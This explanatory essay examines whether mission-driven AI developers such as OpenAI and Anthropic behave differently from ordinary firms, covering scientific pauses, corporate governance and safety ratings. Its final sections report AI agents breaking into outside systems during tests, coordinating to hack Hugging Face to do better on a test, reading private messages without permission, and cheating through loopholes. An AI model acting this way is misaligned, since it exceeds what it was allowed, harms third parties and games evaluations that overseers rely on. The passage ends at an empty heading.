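Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

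About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to end the general pause and match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to avoid the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976.

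The rules bound scientists whom the agency funded, and other federal funders also adopted them. Private companies could choose whether to follow them. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Congress considered bills that would have covered companies but passed none, although some cities, including Cambridge in Massachusetts, wrote their own rules. The meeting's agenda also excluded biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding the weapons programme that later caused the Sverdlovsk accident.

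Belief in the work and competition to publish first both pushed the biologists towards continuing. But the pause lasted only about seven months, the field had few investors, and many of the scientists feared that politicians would impose stricter limits if they did nothing. In a 2008 essay in Nature, Berg urged publicly funded scientists to settle such questions with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the field. The feared dangers did not appear, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules.

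In 2011, 36 years after Asilomar, publicly funded biologists knowingly made a dangerous virus easier to spread. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, both with NIH funding, separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look out for.

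The worry this time was publication rather than secrecy. An American advisory board asked the scientists to leave key details out of their papers, for fear that somebody would copy the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the work, which lasted about a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both teams published in full. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments of this kind, and resumed in 2017 under a new review system. Those rules, like the ones after Asilomar, applied mainly to scientists who wanted public money.

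The researchers took the risk mainly because they believed the work would save lives, and they thought the danger was far lower than their critics did. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an accident that spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby used average accident rates from other laboratories, which may well have been too high for his. But nobody can test a figure like Fouchier's, and it allows almost no chance that he had misunderstood something.

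### Catastrophes that have never happened

Devereaux and colleagues needed 38 million patients to detect a 2% difference in deaths, and deaths are common in hospitals. If fifty reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, there would be one such accident every 200 years on average. If new owners doubled the risk, the average would be one every 100 years, and researchers would probably have to wait centuries to see the difference.

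Researchers therefore count smaller failures and hope that these have the same causes as catastrophes. For reactors this is reasonable, because a fire or an unplanned shutdown can be the first step towards a meltdown. Pressure ulcers are a much weaker guide to how a developer would handle a system that might escape its control. The health studies show that owners with stronger financial incentives can neglect people who cannot protect themselves, but not whether those incentives would raise the risk of a catastrophe, or by how much.

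A single historical case is enough to refute the claim that people who are not seeking profit will avoid reckless risks, and Sverdlovsk does that. But these cases aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often such projects go wrong. A list of cases from companies could look just as bad. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The historical record also has a more basic bias. It can't include a gamble that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it.

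The health studies and the histories seem to conflict: organisations without owners do slightly better on average than firms in the health studies, but governments and publicly funded scientists took some of the largest risks on record in the histories. This is partly because only governments were building atomic bombs, so no firm had the chance to do worse. The organisations also had different reasons to cut corners. A nonprofit nursing home has no enemy to beat and no discovery to make, so giving up profit removes much of its reason to cut them. The Manhattan Project's scientists had both of those motives, and NASA was under pressure to keep to a schedule.

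For a developer of advanced AI, the histories are probably a better guide than the health studies, since it is likely to have rivals and a great discovery in sight whether or not it has shareholders. The health studies are still evidence against adding a strong profit motive to those pressures. The reactors Hausman studied had an outside inspector with the power to shut them down, which the bomb project, the Soviet laboratory and Thiokol's engineers all lacked. Even that safeguard failed for a while at Davis-Besse, where the inspector hesitated to use its power.

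## Can a mission survive the need for capital?

OpenAI's founding donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the company has since said that the nonprofit received only about $130 million. A developer that wants to train the most capable models needs hundreds of times that amount, and most people who can supply that much want a return. Their influence can cause mission drift, in which commercial aims gradually replace an organisation's stated purpose even if its charter stays the same. Hart and Zingales, economists who think companies should pursue what their shareholders want and not only profit, describe a version of this in public companies that they call amoral drift.

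### How a takeover defeats shareholders who care

Suppose most of a company's shareholders want it to do less harm, even at some cost to themselves. Hart and Zingales argue that the company may do the harm anyway, because a bidder can buy the company without asking them to vote on the harm.

In an invented example, each share of a clean company is worth $100. A dirtier policy would raise the value to $120 but do $50 of damage to outsiders for every share. A shareholder who gives other people's losses half the weight of her own would vote against the policy, because she counts the damage as $25 a share and would gain only $20.

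Now a bidder who does not mind the damage offers $110 a share. If she refuses, she gives up $10, and she prevents the damage only if her refusal makes the bid fail. In a company with a million shareholders, that is very unlikely. If the chance is one in a thousand, the $25 shrinks to two and a half cents, so she sells. The others reason the same way, and the bidder gets the company even though most of them would have voted against the plan. Holding out for $120 would probably not help her, because a bidder with a large enough majority can usually force the remaining shareholders to sell at the offer price.

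Directors who foresee a takeover may adopt the dirtier policy themselves, because keeping the company clean would leave its shares cheap enough to attract a bidder who would replace them. Hart and Zingales expect directors to choose that policy even when there is no bidder, because directors believe the law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, summarises their argument and applies it to AI companies.

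Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how investor pressure can work without a takeover. When it went public in 2015, it held a private certificate for companies that meet social and environmental standards. In 2017, after investors complained about the company's costs, the board replaced the chief executive and cut more than a fifth of the staff. Etsy later gave up the certificate because keeping it would have meant changing its legal form.

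In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story that La Nación carried, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis points out that when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, its directors might have thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. But he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

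Founders can protect a company in advance by writing the clean policy into its charter, giving some shares more votes than others, or handing control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic has adopted a version of each. It warns in its prospectus that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger or tender offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Hart and Zingales's bidder would therefore probably fail.

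Protecting a board from removal by investors also makes it hard to remove when it is wrong. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever in response. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. He called the arrangement ill-considered and thought OpenAI had repeated the mistake.

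### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Hart and Zingales had widely held public companies in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private until November 2026, with boards designed to resist shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these boards guarded against the wrong people, because the stronger pressure for profit comes from employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in the company, whom it calls superstakeholders.

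AI companies create superstakeholders because they have little cash but could become very valuable. A start-up can't easily borrow, so it pays scarce engineers partly in shares. It also sells shares to the large technology companies that provide its computing power, and may receive part of the payment as credit for their services. An engineer who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, since she loses her job if it fails and gains little if it triples in value. Shares give her a large part of the gain if a risky decision succeeds.

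A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but engineers can stop the work by leaving, and a supplier can stop it by switching off the servers. The chapter quotes Altman as once saying that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft switched off its servers.

One remedy would tie the size of employees' share awards to safety. For example, staff could receive more shares after three years if the company had met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the mission might set easy goals. The chapter suggests giving the task to an outside body instead, such as Anthropic's trust. Its other objection is that three years is too short if the worst dangers are decades away. Many AI developers now expect those dangers much sooner, which weakens this objection.

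Another remedy is to pay staff in cash and borrow from people who share the mission. A company could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. In either case, owners who pushed the company away from its mission would lose money. It is hard to find enough lenders who will accept such terms, especially for an AI company, which needs a great many.

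Employees' other motives may matter more than the theory implies. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff, many of whom owned its shares, protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Employees who own shares can still care about a mission, but the shares make it expensive for them to act on that concern.

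### OpenAI, from charity to company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, so that it could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff. The first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get whatever was left. OpenAI advised investors to regard the money as something like a donation. It also kept artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, out of its commercial licences. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and $10 billion more in January 2023.

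The nonprofit's board still had full legal authority. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered them jobs. Investors also pressed for his return, and he was back after five days, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

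Staff had a lot of money at stake in an upcoming sale that would let them cash in some of their shares. During the crisis, outside investors were backing away from such deals and considering valuing their own stakes at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. This fits the theory of superstakeholders well, though *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says it can only speculate about what happened.

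The revolt has other explanations. The directors gave staff almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, and many employees liked him or thought the board had behaved badly. It is also unclear whether the board dismissed him over the mission. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a board tried to defend safety against profit, but much stronger evidence that directors with full legal control of a company can't use it if the staff and the main supplier refuse to go along.

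Investors next tried to change the structure itself. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the amount could fall by as much as half if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

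State attorneys general can act against a charity that abandons its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of those states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, not to object to the nonprofit giving up control. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The restructuring went through that October with conditions attached. The nonprofit kept its power over the company's board and over releases, and on questions of safety and security the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. At least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the head of the safety committee, had to be from outside the company's board. Critics count exactly two such directors today, the minimum required. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys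 general before it makes major changes to its governance.

Investors got what they wanted most, an end to the caps on their profits. The nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It may be better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. It will probably be worse off if advanced AI brings the enormous profits that the caps were meant to share with everyone.

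Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million and now runs a rival, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the charitable mission by commercialising the technology with Microsoft. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise to the public. To get an answer on appeal, Musk would first have to overturn the finding on timing. Few others could bring such a case, since normally only a nonprofit's directors or an attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose.

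### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They wanted Google's computing power and money, and they asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. They later negotiated for a separate legal structure. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had proposed a structure often used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI.

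Google said no, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the years of talks were over. By then DeepMind depended heavily on its parent company. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and the parent company had written off about £1.1 billion of its debt that year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had sold the company. By then Google could fund the research without giving up control, and the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to resign. Anthropic's founders wrote their protections into the charter while investors were still competing for a stake. The DeepMind sale still wasn't a disaster for the mission, since Google's money paid for AlphaFold and Hassabis has kept a great deal of influence over the research. But his influence depends on Google's executives wanting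 him to stay.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out. They separate the right to vote from the right to profit:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
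| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners | Generally none | Yes |

The seven founders hold their Class F share through Founder LLC. Each has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides, so four founders can settle any ordinary shareholder vote. The founders also own Class A shares. Together they hold about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

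The trust gained its power gradually. Under the pre-listing charter, it would elect three of five directors once Anthropic had raised $6 billion and eight months had passed, or in May 2027 if that came sooner. Outsiders knew few other details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. The prospectus has since answered part of that complaint by disclosing that nobody can dissolve the trust unless all seven founders agree.

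The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it does not fully control. The trustees choose three of the seven directors on their own, and the shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director can take or lose the seat only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. If the two sides could not agree on a candidate, the trust's directors would hold only three of the six filled seats.

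Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to help decide who fills the trust's decisive seat.

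To dismiss the chief executive, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace directors until a majority agreed. The board could then face a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. During the weekend of that revolt, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The trust does make a sudden dismissal less likely, because the trustees have to act through a board on which the founders have strong influence. But it would not stop employees from quitting if the trustees succeeded.

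Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee currently consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The Novartis chief has experience of testing dangerous products under strict rules, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks.

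Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. An investor would then need several years to take over the elected seats. If the trust's share ended up with somebody who did not support the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

### What Anthropic owes

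Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, of which the company received about $79.4 billion. The underwriters also had an option to buy another 147 million shares. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, puts the total at $93.5 billion if they bought them all, compared with the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised in June after its underwriters used their option.

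Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and a unit of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. The Class N shares they bought generally carry no votes. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) points out that several of the buyers sell Anthropic chips or cloud computing, and would gain from both their shares and their sales if it grew quickly. They are superstakeholders in the Harvard Law Review's sense, and denying them votes does not reduce their main source of power.

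Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at that rate. Before the listing it had about $131 billion on hand. Adding the roughly $105 billion it expected from the listing and the seven companies would cover less than a third of the commitments. The rest must come from customers, lenders or more investors.

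A company with debts like these would find it hard to spend a year testing a model that was ready to sell. In the earlier example, waiting cost the firm $5 billion of profit. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computers it had ordered because it expected to grow fast. It could use them for safety research or rent them to others, so the contracts do not force it to launch anything. But they still create pressure to launch, and no vote by the trust, the founders or anyone else can remove it.

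Employees feel the pressure too. Outside estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* suggest that about 2,800 Anthropic employees could hold vested shares worth at least $1 million, and that 598 could hold at least $100 million. Going public may ease the pressure somewhat once employees are free to sell. Someone with $5 million from selling shares can afford to resign over a dangerous launch, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had to keep the company alive to be paid at all.

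### Who can enforce a public benefit

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, not the other people affected. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

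For Anthropic, $2 million was about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. A campaign group could therefore quite cheaply buy enough shares to sue, but it would probably lose. Judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. A board that read the safety reports, discussed them and launched anyway would be hard to fault. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it can choose its own measures of success.

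*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that ordinary directors already get similar deference when they put workers or neighbours ahead of profit. So the special legal form protects a board that wants to be careful, most importantly when somebody makes a high bid for the company, but does very little to constrain a board that has stopped trying. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

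The trust has the same weakness. A normal trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose rather than for beneficiaries, so somebody else has to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's legal advisers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the company can do so, as can groups of long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake. Those stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let a profitable but dangerous launch go ahead. The trustees also choose their own successors, so no outsider can vote them out.

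OpenAI's mission has better legal protection than Anthropic's in this respect, even though many people regard OpenAI as the company that drifted further. OpenAI's safety rule forbids the company's directors to weigh profit against the mission, and two elected attorneys general can look into it if they do. But the attorneys general have many other duties and few staff who understand AI, and they would first need to learn about the breach. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the job of protecting its purpose.

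### Companies that foundations own

In northern Europe, foundations have controlled large companies for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and other foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the German engineering company. Foundation-controlled companies are rare in America, partly because a 1969 tax law stopped most private foundations from owning more than a fifth of a business.

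Foundation-owned companies do well commercially. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Founders tend to hand over companies that are already successful, so the comparison may overstate the benefits of foundation ownership. Still, the finding is evidence against the fear that a company without ordinary owners must become wasteful.

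Henry Hansmann, whose theory of contract failure explained why donors trust nonprofits, studied Danish foundations with Thomsen. They found better results where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management and its members behaved like owners with an interest in the business. OpenAI has little of that separation, since nearly the same people sit on the boards of its foundation and its company. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that people appointed for one year at a time will come to think like owners.

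Most of this research measures profit, stability and treatment of staff, and little of it measures harm to outsiders. Bosch supplied engine software that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for failing to supervise its staff. Bosch's charitable owner had almost no votes because a separate body of trustees exercises them, and the trustees did not prevent the failure either.

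Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors left in October 2025 after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company. The foundation wanted a bigger overhaul of the board because it thought the directors had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The episode shows that a foundation can replace a board, but this one did so for a commercial reason. Danish foundations also have an outside supervisor, the Danish Business Authority, which can remove foundation directors who break the rules. Anthropic copied the idea of control without a financial stake but has no such supervisor.

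### Was the money worth the control it cost?

Supporters of these structures can point to the amount of money raised, since a careful laboratory that relied on donations could not train a frontier model. Anthropic expected about $105 billion from its listing and the seven technology companies, roughly 800 times what OpenAI's nonprofit collected in donations. Investors accepted a minority of the votes and a warning that the company might make decisions that conflict with its financial interests "short, medium or long-term" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the money put Anthropic in a stronger position and strengthened its resolve to do the right thing (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

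It is less clear what the investors expected of the mission. They may accept that it will sometimes cost them money, or they may think that it attracts customers and talented staff and that Anthropic will seldom act on it when doing so would be expensive. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which fits either belief.

Critics reply that the structures have moved control from ordinary shareholders to people with far more to gain. A typical investor in Anthropic owns a few thousand dollars' worth of shares, while each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The Associated Press reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These commitments are large, but each founder would still keep about $4 billion, and a higher share price would give them more to donate.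 In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, profit is still valuable to a founder who badly wants to spend it on good causes.

The critics have the stronger argument about control, because the structures protect Anthropic's mission mainly against outside investors, who were never best placed to overturn it. The founders may still keep to the mission, and may use their freedom to delay a launch that ordinary shareholders would have demanded. But if they went ahead with it, the trustees would need the support of a seventh director, the staff and probably the suppliers to stop them.

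OpenAI's investors threatened to withhold billions of dollars unless its structure changed, but the nonprofit kept control because two attorneys general had the power to object. They had that power only because OpenAI had started as a charity. To gain the same power over other frontier developers, a government would have to pass a law, such as one letting a public official sue a developer that neglects its stated purpose.

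## Have mission-driven AI developers behaved differently from ordinary companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed themselves to a public purpose, while Google, Meta and xAI are ordinary companies or parts of one. If the purpose makes a difference, the first two should test their models more thoroughly, admit failures sooner and give up revenue for safety more often. Outsiders can check some of this, but they depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

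### Safety ratings

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, graded nine companies in six areas, including risk testing, plans for controlling very capable systems, and protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before that summer's security incidents became public.

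Two earlier studies assessed AI developers' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which twelve developers explain how they will recognise and handle catastrophic risks. Each document was scored on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with 0% for no mention of a criterion and 100% for exemplary treatment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises that companies had made to the American government since 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, and counted a promise as kept only if the company had published evidence of it by the end of 2024.

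| Company | Safety index (an A is 4.0) | Safety framework | White House promises kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in all three, but their lead over Google is sometimes small. OpenAI kept 25 of the 30 promises and Google 23. On the safety index, Google is much closer to OpenAI than to xAI, so the differences among ordinary companies are larger than the gap between the best of them and OpenAI. No company did well at preparing for systems that might escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for that, Google a D, and Meta and xAI failed.

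The index also gives some credit for legal form itself, because one of its 37 indicators is whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit. But the five companies would stay in the same order even if the whole governance area, which includes this indicator, were left out.

A more serious problem is that all three ratings reward companies for what they publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that is careful but publishes little can score below one with a well-written policy, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may not follow its policy. For example, xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are still no standard outside audits that would reveal such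 failures.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no clear advantage over ordinary companies in a rating of general openness. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes the index, which covers topics such as training data and computing power and is produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked in the middle. IBM, an ordinary company, scored 95 out of 100, and xAI scored 14.

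Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published results on how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of completing a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's larger Gemini 4 models, however, did best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in documents.

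Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's first place. Any company also has a commercial reason to stop its models from cheating, because customers dislike it.

### Promises that the companies weakened

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now says only that it will consider a pause, and that its decision will depend partly on its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause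 if it lacked a significant lead.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause nine months before it sold shares to the public, which looks bad. But it also had a reason unrelated to investors, since stopping alone may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined every company's safety framework. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B-, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own promises to pause.

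*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of these frameworks, commitment by commitment. The table adds up the changes at each company. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Company | Revisions compared | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
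| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

When Anthropic and OpenAI changed an existing commitment, they weakened it about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for Google DeepMind, 65% for xAI and 46% for Meta. One would expect the opposite if a public purpose made promises last longer.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic had promised more, so it had more to take back. The count also gives a small change of wording the same weight as the loss of the promise to pause. It leaves out five smaller revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy, though Zhu traced one separately and found only five substantive changes. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Even so, the totals are so lopsided that a few dozen errors would not reverse them.

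Anthropic is more open than the others about most of its revisions because it is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies. xAI published no account of its changes. But Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it had loosened its promises, but readers could not have worked out 58 of the 86 changes from that explanation. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

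Google DeepMind was no clearer. It had defined one danger level as AI that substantially sped up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It then removed the 2x figure when it announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

### Who admitted the break-ins, and when

In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests run by the same Israeli contractor, Irregular. Irregular had failed to isolate the tests from the internet, and OpenAI says its models had been told they were in a simulation. Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

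These break-ins are therefore weak evidence about whose models are safest, but they are better evidence of how the companies handle bad news, because Irregular notified the developers at about the same time, in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened next. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, within days, that its models had breached three organisations. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their cases by some point in August. Google did not confirm until mid-September, when Bloomberg reported it, that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

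Anthropic was quickest and Google slowest, as the theory of mission-driven developers predicts, but OpenAI was not clearly quicker than Meta. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to hurry, because a far more serious incident at OpenAI had just become public and reporters were likely to look for other incidents.

In that incident, on 11 to 13 July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated through a message board and broke into Hugging Face to do better on a security test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It published that report in late August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. That is a full account by the industry's standards,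 but Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

More cases became public in September. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including American government ones. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known harm. Altman said on X that OpenAI's review had been slower than he would have liked.

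California sued OpenAI in mid-November, claiming that it had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled consumers about safety. According to Inc. Russia, the state cites at least 80 security incidents in its complaint and says that OpenAI had privately warned dozens of organisations about break-ins, most of which it had not made public. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and objects that the state has singled it out for a problem that every large developer has. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that twelve states are suing OpenAI.

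Google, Meta and xAI may have reported fewer incidents because they looked less or disclosed less, so these numbers do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic have the most dangerous models. In the autumn, outsiders exposed two problems at ordinary companies. Reuters obtained internal posts in which Meta's staff complained that the company's Muse agent had read private messages without permission. The security firm NewCore reported that two of xAI's agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its staff's accounts, even after one owner repeatedly told the agent not to act on its own.

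### Pauses after the incidents

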